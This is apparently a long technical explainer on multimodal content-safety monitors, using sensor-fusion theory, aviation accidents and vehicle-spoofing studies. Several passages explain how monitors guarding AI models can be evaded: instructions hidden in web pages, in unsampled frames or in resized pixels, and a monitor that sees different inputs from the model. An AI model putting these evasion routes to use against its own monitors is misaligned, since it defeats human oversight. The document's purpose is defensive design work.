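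Detection is even harder to protect this way when the harm exists only in the combination of channels. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, tested an MMCert-style defence on items from the Hateful Memes dataset whose text and image are each harmless alone. The defence couldn't guarantee its verdict on any of them, whatever share of each channel the samples kept. If the decisive word and the decisive part of the image each survive in half the samples, both survive together in only a quarter, and the other samples look harmless. Larger samples preserve more of the meaning, but they also let in more of the tampering.

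Delattre and colleagues' alternative adds random noise to the text and the image together and runs the safety filter on many noisy copies. It treats the item as unsafe if the filter flags more than a share τ of the copies, and it proves how much alteration that verdict can survive. For changes to the image alone, the guaranteed distance is

σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of copies the filter flags, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. If the filter flags 84% of the copies, the distance is about σ with τ at 50%, and about 2σ with τ at 16%. A low τ therefore protects harmful verdicts better, but it also flags harmless items that the filter finds suspicious in only a fifth of their copies. Delattre and colleagues also prove that separate guarantees for text and image don't add up to one for the pair.

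A monitor can treat inconsistency between channels as a warning instead of discarding the odd channel. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) presents FlowGuard, which compares what a model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone and from both. It learns the normal relationship between these predictions from harmless inputs and flags departures from it. FlowGuard reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to under 15%, while reducing usefulness by less than 3%. An operator would still need to check how often it flags satire and news reports, whose channels can conflict for legitimate reasons.

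Operators who combine scores can also use a one-sided limit, which caps how much any channel can subtract from the total but not how much it can add. Suppose the footage in a post adds 4 to the log-odds of harm, the caption subtracts 6, and the monitor flags posts above 2. The sum is −2, so the post passes. If no channel can subtract more than 1, the sum is 3 and the monitor flags the post. Rewording a caption to look innocent then does little to offset the evidence from the footage.

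The same limit can stop honest context from clearing a harmless post, as the product description does for the sealed DVD. An operator can block fewer such posts by sending a post to a reviewer instead of blocking it whenever the limit alone changes the verdict. The limit does not help when the altered channel is the only one that contains the harm. If tampering lowers the voice's own score in the bus-stop clip, no combining rule can recover the threat from the caption and the frames, so the protection has to come from a more robust audio detector.

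## When does cross-checking between channels stop protecting?

Most defences against a tampered channel compare it with the channels that the attacker left alone. They work only if most channels are untampered and the channels fail independently. In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several channels wrong together, so even complete agreement between them is not evidence that they are right.

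### The one-half limit

Suppose a large number of identical detectors check the same item. Each raises an alarm on a share PD of harmful items and a share PF of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. An attacker controls a fraction α of the detectors and reverses their outputs. The operator doesn't know which detectors the attacker controls.

A detector picked at random raises an alarm on a harmful item with probability

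(1 − α)PD + α(1 − PD)

and on a harmless item with probability

(1 − α)PF + α(1 − PF).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap that the monitor can use to distinguish harmful items from harmless ones:

(1 − 2α)(PD − PF)

With a PD of 0.9 and a PF of 0.1, the gap shrinks like this:

| Dishonest detectors | Alarms on harmful items | Alarms on harmless items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
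| 20% | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| 40% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

When an attacker controls half the sensors, the combined reports contain no information about the item. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) calls such a system blind, meaning that it can do no better than decide from the base rate of harm. Engineers call a sensor that an attacker controls "Byzantine". *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Rawat, Anand and colleagues, 2011) studied the problem in networks of radios that pool their reports to find unused frequencies.

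The proof in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) also covers attackers who change only some reports. Let p be the chance that a dishonest detector turns an alarm into silence, and q the chance that it turns silence into an alarm. The gap is then

[1 − α(p + q)](PD − PF)

which reaches zero when α = 1/(p + q). Since p and q can't exceed 1, the attacker needs at least half of the detectors. A detector that has broken down and never fires does less damage. It has a p of 1 and a q of 0, so the gap stays above zero until every detector has failed.

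An attacker who already knows whether the item is harmful needs to control fewer detectors. Marano, Matta and Tong analysed such attackers in 2009. If the dishonest detectors always fire on harmless items and never on harmful ones, the gap is (1 − α)(PD − PF) − α. In the example, the gap reaches zero when α = 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

The limit also assumes that the operator can't identify the dishonest detectors. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out that using the Chair-Varshney log-odds rule requires knowing which detectors are dishonest and how often they reverse their reports. An honest alarm in the example adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to the log-odds of harm. An alarm from a detector known to reverse every report subtracts 2.2, so that detector is as useful as an honest one. If the operator knows only that 20% are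 dishonest, each alarm adds ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.0.

Reversing every report has a drawback for the attacker, because reversed reports still carry information about the truth. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) finds that attackers sometimes do better by making their reports as uninformative as possible.

Keeping compromised detectors below half of the total also gives little assurance when a monitor has only three or four, because the guarantee holds only as the number of detectors grows large. Suppose three detectors with independent errors decide by majority, each with a 10% miss rate. If none is compromised, the majority misses 2.8% of harmful items. If one reverses its reports, the majority misses 17.2%, which is worse than using one uncompromised detector alone.

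### Marzullo's rule for sensors that report ranges

In 1990, Keith Marzullo published a rule for combining readings from physical sensors when some may be faulty. Each sensor reports a quantity, such as a distance, with a margin of error. This gives an interval, which always contains the true value if the sensor is correct. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the rule finds every value that lies in at least n − f intervals and returns the range from the lowest to the highest of them. At least n − f sensors are correct, so this range always contains the true value.

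Suppose four sensors report an obstacle at 10–12, 11–13, 11.5–12.5 and 20–22 metres, and at most one sensor is faulty. The rule keeps only the values that fall within at least three of these intervals, so it returns 11.5–12 metres.

The guaranteed precision of the answer depends on the number of faults. If up to f of the n intervals may be faulty, each end of the returned range lies in at least n − f intervals, so at least n − 2f intervals contain both ends.

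- If f is less than a third of n, at least one of those intervals comes from a correct sensor. The answer is then no wider than that sensor's own interval.
- If f is at least a third but less than half, the answer is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be faulty.
- If f is half or more, the answer can be arbitrarily wide.

A monitor can use this rule when it estimates the same quantity from several channels, such as a speaker's age from the face, voice and wording. Harm isn't such a quantity, because detectors that disagree about it can each be right about their own channel.

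The rule also depends on the operator's choice of f, the number of faulty sensors to allow for. If two of three sensors are faulty but the operator allowed for only one, the rule can return a narrow range that excludes the true value. Systems that reject outliers can also exclude the true value when two faulty readings agree, as happened on an Airbus in 2008.

### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

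On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T crashed into the sea off the French coast during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The Airbus A320 was due to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, two of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, stuck permanently during level flight. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift.

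Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze at altitude. In findings that Albright reproduces in a case study, investigators reported that the sensors had stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both readings were normal for cruising, and the aircraft's monitoring system did not warn the crew of the blockage.

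The A320's flight computers compared the three sensors and rejected any that differed too much from the others. Suppose two sensors were frozen at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees while the true angle rose to 15. The average of the three readings would be 7.7, and the correct reading would be the furthest from it. On flight 888T, the computers rejected the working sensor in this way and kept the two frozen ones.

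The crew then slowed the aircraft to test the system that prevents a stall, and waited for it to act. It never did, because the accepted readings stayed at cruising values. Sensor 3 still worked and triggered a separate stall warning, but the crew lost control during the recovery.

The voting logic was only one cause. The crew also improvised the test at about 4,000 feet, far below the altitude in Airbus's manual, and didn't adjust the tail surface that was holding the nose up.

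One independent check did reveal the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight partly from the angle of attack. Another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned, so frozen water in a sensor couldn't affect the result. The two results disagreed, but the crew didn't notice the message to check the weight.

### A working sensor reported as the faulty one

A similar fault had the opposite effect in November 2014, on an Airbus A321 carrying 109 people from Bilbao. The German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) describes how two sensors froze during the climb. As the aircraft sped up, its computers lowered the angle at which stall protection begins, until the frozen readings exceeded it. The protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft wasn't close to a stall. At one point the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

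The computers again rejected the working sensor, and a maintenance message listed it as faulty. The crew switched off its data unit, which didn't help. Technicians on the ground, who had received all three readings by data link, suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. When the crew switched off one of those two units, the stall protection stopped, and the pilots could hold the aircraft level normally and landed safely.

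The same pattern in a monitor could cause a miss or a false alarm, and a log of rejected channels could list the wrong one as faulty. An operator should therefore keep every detector's output, including any the monitor rejected, so that a reviewer can look at all of it, as the technicians did.

Testing each sensor alone might not have exposed the danger. The manufacturer later examined the A321's three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. A calculation that treats the sensors as independent would also understate the risk. If each sensor freezes independently on one flight in 10,000, two or more of the three freeze together on about three flights in 100 million. If a careless rinse causes two to freeze together on one flight in a million, it produces more than 30 times as many of these failures as independent freezing does.

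A monitor's detectors can all fail for the same reason. If the program that unpacks uploaded videos drops everything after the first minute, the frame detector, the sound detector and the speech recogniser all miss a threat in the second minute. They may then agree that the video is harmless because of that one fault. A check that doesn't use the unpacking program could reveal the problem, such as comparing the length listed in the file with the length of video that each detector received.

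### When a spoofed GPS signal dominates

Sensor fusion can also fail when only one source is false, if the others are too uncertain to outweigh it. Self-driving cars often estimate their position by combining GPS, motion sensors, and laser (lidar) measurements matched to a map. A common method weights each source by the inverse of its variance, so a source with a smaller expected error gets more influence.

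Suppose GPS normally has a typical error of 0.5 metres and lidar 0.1 metres. With only these two sources, the weight on GPS is

(1/0.5²) / (1/0.5² + 1/0.1²) = 4/104, or about 4%.

A spoofed GPS signal that is wrong by one metre then moves the estimate by about four centimetres. If the car enters a stretch with few landmarks and lidar's typical error rises to one metre, the weight on GPS becomes 4/5 and the same false signal moves the estimate by 80 centimetres.

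Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit moments when other position sources are uncertain to mislead the localisation system of Baidu's Apollo, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. The attacker spoofs GPS by a small amount until the car begins to drift, which reveals this uncertainty, and then rapidly increases the error. The fused position soon differs so much from the lidar result that the system treats lidar as the outlier.

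Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles. A false reading can change what the vehicle does only if it dominates the fusion step and survives the later steps. For example, attackers using current equipment have difficulty faking a lidar obstacle within five metres of a car. But a fake vehicle that moves at medium range for several frames can pass through the tracking software, which then predicts a collision and makes the car brake.

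The attacker in Shen and colleagues' study has to wait for the other sources to become uncertain, but an uploader can create that uncertainty by blurring a video or playing loud music over speech, then adding a clear and harmless caption. A model may then follow the caption, as the blurring tests on Qwen3-VL showed. A safer rule would be to refer the item when one channel is low quality, rather than trust the caption more.

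### Fake lidar points that match the camera image

An attacker can also defeat a cross-check by choosing false data that are consistent with the other sensors, without making those sensors uncertain. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on eight algorithms that detect objects around a car, three using lidar alone and five combining it with a camera. The simulated attacker could add up to 200 false lidar points but couldn't tamper with the camera or inspect the software.

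In a simple version of the attack, the false points form a car where the camera shows nothing. Fusion protected well against this, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some algorithms. A cleverer attacker places the points directly in front of or behind a real car. These points match the picture because a single camera image shows an object's direction but not its distance. The car could be anywhere inside a widening cone, which Hallyburton and colleagues call a frustum.

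All eight algorithms were significantly vulnerable to this attack, including those with a camera. The five fusion algorithms covered three designs:

- In the first, the findings from one sensor guide the search in the other's data.
- In the second, the system joins features from both sensors.
- In the third, used by Apollo, each sensor detects objects separately, and the system combines the results when it tracks them.

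Moving the fusion point therefore didn't remove the weakness, because the camera had no measurement of distance in any of the designs. The attack could create a false object, hide a real one or shift its apparent position. It also got past existing defences against lidar spoofing. The attacker needed only the rough location of the real car, and a random cluster of points worked about as well as a car-shaped one.

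A cross-check can catch only false data about something that both channels record. In the bus-stop clip, a monitor might compare the transcript with the caption to see whether they are about the same meeting. An uploader who speaks in a menacing voice could still pass that check, because neither text records tone. Before relying on a cross-check, a designer should list which facts at least two channels record and which appear in only one.

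Sensors that measure different things can still share a hardware weakness. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that use signals a sensor was never meant to receive, such as laser light that a microphone records as a voice command. It concludes that combining several sensors can't completely defend against such attacks. Electromagnetic interference, for instance, can enter through the amplifiers, converters and cables that many kinds of sensor contain, so a microphone and a motion sensor with similar electronics may fail together.

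### One author for every channel

Sensor researchers usually assume a limited attacker. In *SoK*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe the standard attacker as someone outside the vehicle who can change its surroundings or interfere with its sensors but can't alter its settings or install software. The attacker also needs separate equipment for each kind of sensor. They cite a pen-sized GPS spoofer that cost $223 and a laser system for spoofing lidar priced above $1,000. Every extra sensor therefore makes the attack more expensive and harder to coordinate.

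Cross-checking gives a platform monitor less protection when one person writes the caption, chooses the picture, records the voice and edits the video. That person can add another channel with a little typing or recording, so three innocent-looking channels are closer to one witness giving the same account three times than to three separate witnesses.

The one-half limit also changes, because an uploader controls only their own posts. Suppose the uploader keeps a fraction α of the detectors silent on harmful posts, while other people's harmless posts still trigger alarms at the usual rate PF. The harmful posts then look ordinary on average when

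(1 − α)PD = PF, or α = 1 − PF/PD.

With a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, the limit is 89% of the detectors. That many would be hard to compromise if they were separate physical sensors. But an uploader can manipulate all the channels, so the higher limit offers little protection.

Monitors have one advantage over cars. A false GPS signal only has to mislead a machine, but a threat works only if its victim understands it. An uploader who removes every sign of menace from the caption, voice and picture is no longer sending a threat. The harmful meaning has to remain clear to the intended audience, so a monitor that interprets the content as well as that audience does could still find it. This advantage is smaller when the audience knows a private code, or when the recipient is an AI model that can follow instructions a person wouldn't notice.

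Some items have several authors. For example, a user may ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page in which a stranger has hidden instructions. The user's question is independent evidence of what the assistant should do, so a hidden request that conflicts with it is suspicious. In a live stream, bystanders may say things the broadcaster didn't plan. A monitor should therefore record who produced each channel, where it can, and count authors instead of channels when it uses agreement as evidence.

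The assistant's response is only partly independent of the prompt, because the user may have chosen the prompt to control what the model would write. Checking both can catch an attack that makes the prompt look harmless but leaves obvious harm in the response. Checking both offers less protection if the user also asks for the response in code.

### Evidence from outside the post

A monitor can recover some independence by using different detectors or by looking beyond the content. These protect against different failures:

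| Added evidence | What it helps against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A separately trained detector | Mistakes peculiar to the first detector | Both may have learned from similar data |
| A different encoder | Alterations aimed at one encoder | The same alteration may fool both |
| Account history | Content that looks harmless in every channel | The uploader can open or buy another account |
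| Signed provenance data | False claims about a file's origin | Many files have none, and an authentic file can still be harmful |
| Reports from viewers | Harm that every detector misses | Reports arrive late, and groups can file false ones |

Account history can be almost as strong evidence as a detector's alarm. Suppose 1% of all posts are harmful, but 10% of posts from accounts with several recent violations are harmful. Knowing that a post comes from such an account adds about 2.4 to its log-odds of harm, compared with 2.9 for an alarm from the text detector in the earlier example.

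An account's history of violations is independent evidence only if the violations were real. If a detector often mistakes one group's slang for abuse, and the platform counts each flag as a violation, that group's accounts build up bad histories, which then appear to confirm the detector's next mistake. Counting only violations that a person has confirmed after seeing the post reduces this problem. Even then, history shows what an account did before, so it is better suited to deciding which posts get a closer look than to blocking them.

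Provenance data records which device or program created a file and how later programs edited it. A cryptographic signature lets others detect changes to that record. The record can show that footage presented as new came from an older file, which the footage alone may not reveal. But it is little help in judging harm, since the student's phone could correctly sign the bus-stop clip as an original recording.

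### Blind spots that detectors share

Separately trained detectors reduce misses only to the extent that they miss different items. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of harmful posts, and the monitor flags a post if any of them fires. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of harmful posts. Now suppose that 3% of harmful posts use a new code word that none of them recognises, while their other errors remain independent. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but together they miss 3.04%. Adding more detectors that also miss the code word wouldn't bring the rate below 3%.

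OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni may share errors because they have the same base model and overlapping training data. In the outside test of harmful requests presented as video alone, OmniGuard flagged 26% and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 8%. Even if they flagged entirely different videos, together they would have caught only 34%, less than the 38% their untuned base model caught.

Those totals don't show whether the monitors' errors are correlated. If the errors were independent, both monitors would miss the same 68% of the videos, which is close to the minimum overlap possible with such high miss rates. Measuring the correlation requires both monitors' verdicts on each item, but developers usually publish only averages.

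In Mercari's test, a second classifier from a different developer caught only about two of the roughly 16 adult listings that the first had missed. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the second would have to miss nearly 90% of all adult listings to catch so few. It is more likely that their errors overlap heavily, although the sample is small and the second classifier may have used a cautious threshold.

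General language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The questions didn't concern safety, but the result suggests that buying a second monitor from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

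An operator can measure the overlap by counting the harmful items that both detectors miss. If each detector misses 10% of harmful items and their misses are independent, about 10 of every 1,000 should get past both. If 60 do, the second detector misses 60% of the items that the first one misses, so it provides much less backup than its 10% miss rate suggests. The operator should count separately for each policy category and language, because an overall average can hide a shared gap in one of them.

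The test items must also come from somewhere other than the detectors' own flags. A test set built from flagged posts contains no items that every detector missed, so it would make the detectors look more independent than they are. Viewer reports and human review of randomly chosen posts can each supply some of the missing items. Random review takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful and 6% of those get past both detectors, reviewers would have to check about 1,700 posts to find one that both missed.

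## How does a monitor know that its channels describe the same thing?

Agreement between channels is evidence only if the channels describe the same person, object or event. Sensor engineers first align the data from different sensors in time and space (registration), then determine which reports belong to the same object (association). A monitor needs both steps, and much of the work happens in preprocessing code before any classifier runs.

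### Aligning clocks and matching reports

If two ships track an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second and one ship's clock is a second off, their reported positions for the aircraft will differ by 250 metres. An error of one degree in a radar's heading shifts a target 50 kilometres away by about 870 metres. Engineers can measure these offsets by having both radars track an aircraft that broadcasts its position, and can then subtract them from the radars' readings.

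Association usually starts with a gate, which limits how far apart two reports can be and still count as one object. For reports at x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, a common test is

(x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) < 9

If both typical errors are 50 metres, the gate allows a difference of about 212 metres. The clock error produces a larger difference than that, so the system lists one aircraft as two. If a second aircraft is inside the gate, the system may attach the report to that one instead.

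### When fusion costs more than it gains

*The Dynamics of Information Fusion* (Kessel, 2006) gives an example from sea patrols. The crew of a surveillance aircraft photographs a ship and hails it by radio, but a different ship, far away, answers. The answers don't fit the heading or deck equipment of the ship in the photograph, so the crew becomes suspicious.

Kessel then simulated two equally good sensors and a rule that raises an alarm only if both sensors do. When every report was correctly matched, the two sensors together beat either one alone. To imitate two ships close together, Kessel grouped the cases into pairs and swapped one sensor's readings within some of the pairs. The advantage disappeared when about 20% of the matches were wrong. At 50%, the two sensors together did worse than either one alone.

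In a calculation with Kessel's settings, each sensor alone detects 84% of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 16%.

| Wrong matches | Targets detected by the pair | False alarms by the pair | Targets one sensor detects at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 2.5% | 52% |
| Half | 56% | 5.2% | 65% |

Kessel also points out that the more independent two sources are, the more they can add to each other, but the harder they are to match.

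Poor matching can degrade results even when one sensor is precise. *Fusion of sensors with dissimilar measurement/tracking accuracies* (1993) considers a cluster of targets that one sensor can separate and the other can't. It reports that the fused track can then be worse than the worst sensor's, and that the remedy is to change the association algorithm. The study also found similar performance whether the system combined raw measurements or finished tracks. Changing where fusion happens may therefore help little in a system whose main problem is matching.

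The more a monitor relies on relationships between channels, the more it depends on matching them correctly. Suppose a post contains both mushroom photos, each with the caption that makes it harmful. If a program matches each photo with the wrong caption, both pairs look harmless, and even a perfect joint model passes them. Its accuracy on such posts is 100% minus the share with swapped captions. A rule that adds up harm scores for the whole post gets the same total despite the swap, but it couldn't detect this harm even with correct matching.

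### The identification signal on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the airliner hadn't answered the cruiser's radio warnings. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments from senior officers.

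Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which equipment on the aircraft answers with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II codes. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout its flight. About three minutes after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes reported a Mode II code. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters and labelled the airliner an F-14.

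Fogarty concluded that the operator had mistaken a reply from elsewhere for the airliner's. The operator's display accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which didn't change as the selected aircraft moved. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds while the display was still reading replies from near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could have let a signal from a military aircraft on the ground reach the ship.

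The ship's main computer system always tied a reply to a specific track, and it held only the Mode III code for the airliner. Another crew member recalled querying the aircraft again and receiving only Mode III. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the distance setting follow the selected track.

Senior officers accepted this explanation with reservations. General George Crist wrote that nobody could verify where the signal came from, though a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas was a plausible source. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, didn't consider the error critical, because without it the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

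The later dispute is about a different error, crew members' reports that the aircraft was descending. The ship's recordings show that it climbed until the missiles hit. Fogarty attributed the reports largely to stress and suggested that someone might have confused range with altitude. But in *The Fog of War* (2018), Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, writes that the captain asked about track 4474, the airliner's earlier number. By then, the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. Dotterway's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Naval Postgraduate School, 1992), also supports the captain's account of a track-number problem and a second aircraft, and gives stress less weight.

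Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the ships' data link because no two aircraft shared the airliner's new number, 4131, but that doesn't show what happened to its old number, 4474. The official timeline lists a track 4474 about 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, two minutes before the missiles hit. The crew later reported 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. This fits Cox's explanation, but it doesn't prove which track the captain's question referred to.

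A monitor can make both kinds of mistake. If a clip's audio runs late, a fixed time window will attach a voice to the wrong scene, much as the fixed distance setting attached a signal to the wrong aircraft. If a user deletes the second of five pictures and the program reuses its number for the next one, renumbering the rest in turn, a stored score for "picture 3" will be attached to the wrong picture.

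### Speakers, captions and pictures

Matching channels is easier for a platform than for a warship because the upload usually shows which caption, soundtrack and video belong to one post. But the monitor still has to work out who is speaking and what the words refer to. In the bus-stop clip, an off-screen speaker threatens the person in the picture, so a program that assigns every voice to the visible face would attribute the threat to the victim.

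Even identifying who spoke when is error-prone. *PromptTTSD* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best system for this task had an error rate of 11.2%, mostly from missed speech and confusion between speakers. That figure can't be compared directly with Kessel's 20%, because it includes speech that the system missed. One wrong label can reverse the monitor's verdict, for example when a streamer reads out a threat from a viewer and the transcript attributes the viewer's earlier words to the streamer.

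Combining scores for a whole item avoids some of these errors but causes others. AudioGuard has a rule that fires when a child's voice is combined with sexual content. On an hour-long recording, it could fire because one minute contains an adult scene and another contains a child's voice in an unrelated advertisement. The operator would need scores for each segment to see that the two never occur together.

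The finest match a monitor needs therefore depends on its fusion level:

| Fusion level | What the monitor has to match | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | Pixels or frames, to the same place and instant | Link a spoken name to the person in the next shot |
| Feature-level fusion | Segments, such as one sentence and the pictures shown during it | Join a threat to the following scene |
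| Late fusion | Whole items | Add a caption's score to another post's video |

These are minimums, and a late-fusion rule that combines specific facts, as AudioGuard's does, may also need segments. A joint model with a separate encoder for each channel needs frame-level timing to relate a sound to what is on screen at that moment. Text conversion needs times and speaker labels in the transcript, or the language model could match words to the wrong picture.

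A mismatch between sound and picture may also be deliberate, as in voice-overs and dubbed jokes. A monitor should therefore check timing against the file's timestamps rather than infer it from whether the sound matches the picture.

No one appears to have published a test of how a safety monitor's error rates change when the soundtracks of harmful and harmless clips are out of sync with the video. An operator could run one by delaying the soundtracks by, say, half a second, two seconds and five seconds, and interpret the results as in the frame-shuffling test.

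### Moments between sampled frames

Even perfect timestamps don't help if the monitor never receives the relevant frame. If it samples one frame per second at random times, an image that appears for half a second has at most a 50% chance of being sampled. If a speaker says "look what's in my bag" and a gun appears only between two samples, the monitor receives the words but no image of the gun.

The gaps between frames are wider in long videos. *SafeLens* (2026), a video monitor, uses 2 to 20 frames per video in its experiments, and at most one per second. If the frames are evenly spaced, a ten-minute video gets one about every 30 seconds. GuardReasoner-Omni's limit of 128 frames would give one about every five seconds.

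In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of frame rate on 81-frame clips from a video generator, each about five seconds long. They counted how many harmful frames a viewer would see before each monitor stopped the clip.

| Monitor | Average harmful frames shown |
|---|---|
| None | 46.25 |
| Image classifier, 1 frame per second | 14.20 |
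| Image classifier, 2 frames per second | 12.10 |
| Image classifier, 16 frames per second (every frame) | 9.36 |
| Video model, every chunk | 0.91 |

Checking every frame instead of one per second removed about a third of the remaining exposure, so sampling gaps explain only part of the image classifier's failures. The video model, which read each chunk of about 12 frames as a short clip, removed far more exposure. But the comparison favours the video model, because Cao and colleagues also used it as one of the five tests that decided which chunks were harmful. The video model is also larger and a different kind of classifier, so its lead doesn't show how much reading frames together helps.

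In *CLARA*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for hateful videos and found that raising its budget from 40 to 120 frames per video did not steadily improve its performance. The best budget was 40 frames on HateMM and 80 on the Chinese part of MultiHateClip. The classifier averages the frames within each clip, so additional frames can dilute the signal from a brief image. Hateful videos also carry much of their evidence in words, and extra frames add little to that evidence.

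A monitor could use the other channels to choose which video frames to sample, taking extra ones when the speech recogniser picks up phrases such as "look at this" or a sound detector detects a bang. This only works if the channels' timestamps are aligned, since a two-second offset would make the monitor take the extra frames from the wrong moment.

### Where the cuts fall

Monitors often split long recordings into chunks, which can separate a threat from the words or pictures that explain it. If a program cuts every ten seconds, a four-second sentence has a 40% chance of being split. The first chunk might end with "tomorrow I'm going to" and the second might begin with a name.

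Zhang and colleagues compared fixed ten-second clips with clips cut at the boundaries of spoken sentences. A speech recogniser supplied the boundary times, and each pause longer than a second became its own clip. The program then combined the words, sound and frames from each clip. The table gives macro F1.

| Dataset | Ten-second clips | Sentence-based clips |
|---|---|---|
| HateMM | 0.829 | 0.872 |
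| MultiHateClip, Chinese | 0.655 | 0.734 |
| MultiHateClip, English | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| DeHate | 0.633 | 0.659 |

Sentence-based clips did better on all four datasets, though the English gain of 0.020 is smaller than the variation between that dataset's test rounds (0.042). Zhang and colleagues tested the fixed clips with settings chosen for sentence-based clips, which may have put the fixed clips at a disadvantage. The two methods also produce clips of different lengths, so the gain may not come entirely from better boundaries.

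Even when the boundaries are good, a monitor needs to connect the clips. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the clips' features instead of using a network that relates clips to each other, macro F1 fell from 0.734 to 0.502 on the Chinese videos and by 0.04 to 0.09 on the other datasets.

Overlapping chunks are a simpler protection. If each ten-second chunk repeats the last five seconds of the one before, any event of up to five seconds falls entirely within at least one chunk. The monitor then processes about twice as much material. Overlap doesn't help when a speaker gives a name in the first minute and makes the threat in the tenth, so the monitor also needs to carry a summary or a list of people and places from chunk to chunk.

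### When the monitor and the model receive different inputs

A monitor that protects an AI model must also match its own input to the input the model receives. If an assistant samples two frames per second and its monitor samples one, the monitor does not receive half of the assistant's frames, and an attacker can put written instructions in those.

Resizing creates a similar gap. The frames in SafeLens's experiments are 384 by 384 pixels. If a program squeezes a 1920-by-1080 frame to that size, letters 20 pixels high shrink to about 7 pixels and may become unreadable to the monitor, while a model that receives the original frame could still follow the instruction they spell out. A crude resizing program that keeps every fifth pixel in each direction discards 96% of the picture, and an attacker can arrange the remaining pixels to form a different image. If the model receives the resized picture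 but the monitor checks the full-size one, the monitor would miss that image.

The most reliable solution is to run the monitor on the exact frames, pixels and audio that the model will process, after all resizing and sampling. If the monitor can't accept images that large, it can check them in overlapping tiles, along with a small version of the whole image. Developers should confirm that the inputs still match whenever they update the model or the monitor, because a new model version may sample more frames or accept larger images while the monitor stays the same.

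People on a platform see the whole video at full speed. The monitor can't match what they see by copying another program's settings, but it can avoid sampling at predictable times. If it always takes one frame per second, exactly on the second, an uploader can place a half-second image between frames. A random starting point gives the monitor a 50% chance of catching that image, and a second pass with a new random starting point raises the chance to 75%.

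## How do delay, cost and upkeep shape the choice?

A second pass over each video makes a monitor more likely to catch a brief image but doubles the computing. On a platform with millions of uploads a day, cost limits which designs an operator can run on every item. In a live conversation, delay can rule out even an accurate design.

### Running costs and waiting times

| Design | Work on every item | Wait before a verdict | Work after a rule for one channel changes |
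|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversion | Speech recognition, captioning and a text judge | The slowest converter, then the judge | Edit or retrain the judge; a rule about tone needs a new converter |
| Separate detectors | A small model per channel | The slowest detector | Retrain one detector and recalibrate its score |
| Separate encoders, shared network | An encoder per channel and a small network | The slowest encoder, then the network | Retrain the network and retest every channel |
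| Joint model | One large model | All inputs, then one long pass | Rewrite the policy prompt, or retrain, and retest every channel |

If a monitor flags an item when any one of its separate detectors fires, it can block the item at the first alarm but can't clear it until the slowest detector has finished. A joint model has to wait for all the inputs before it can do either.

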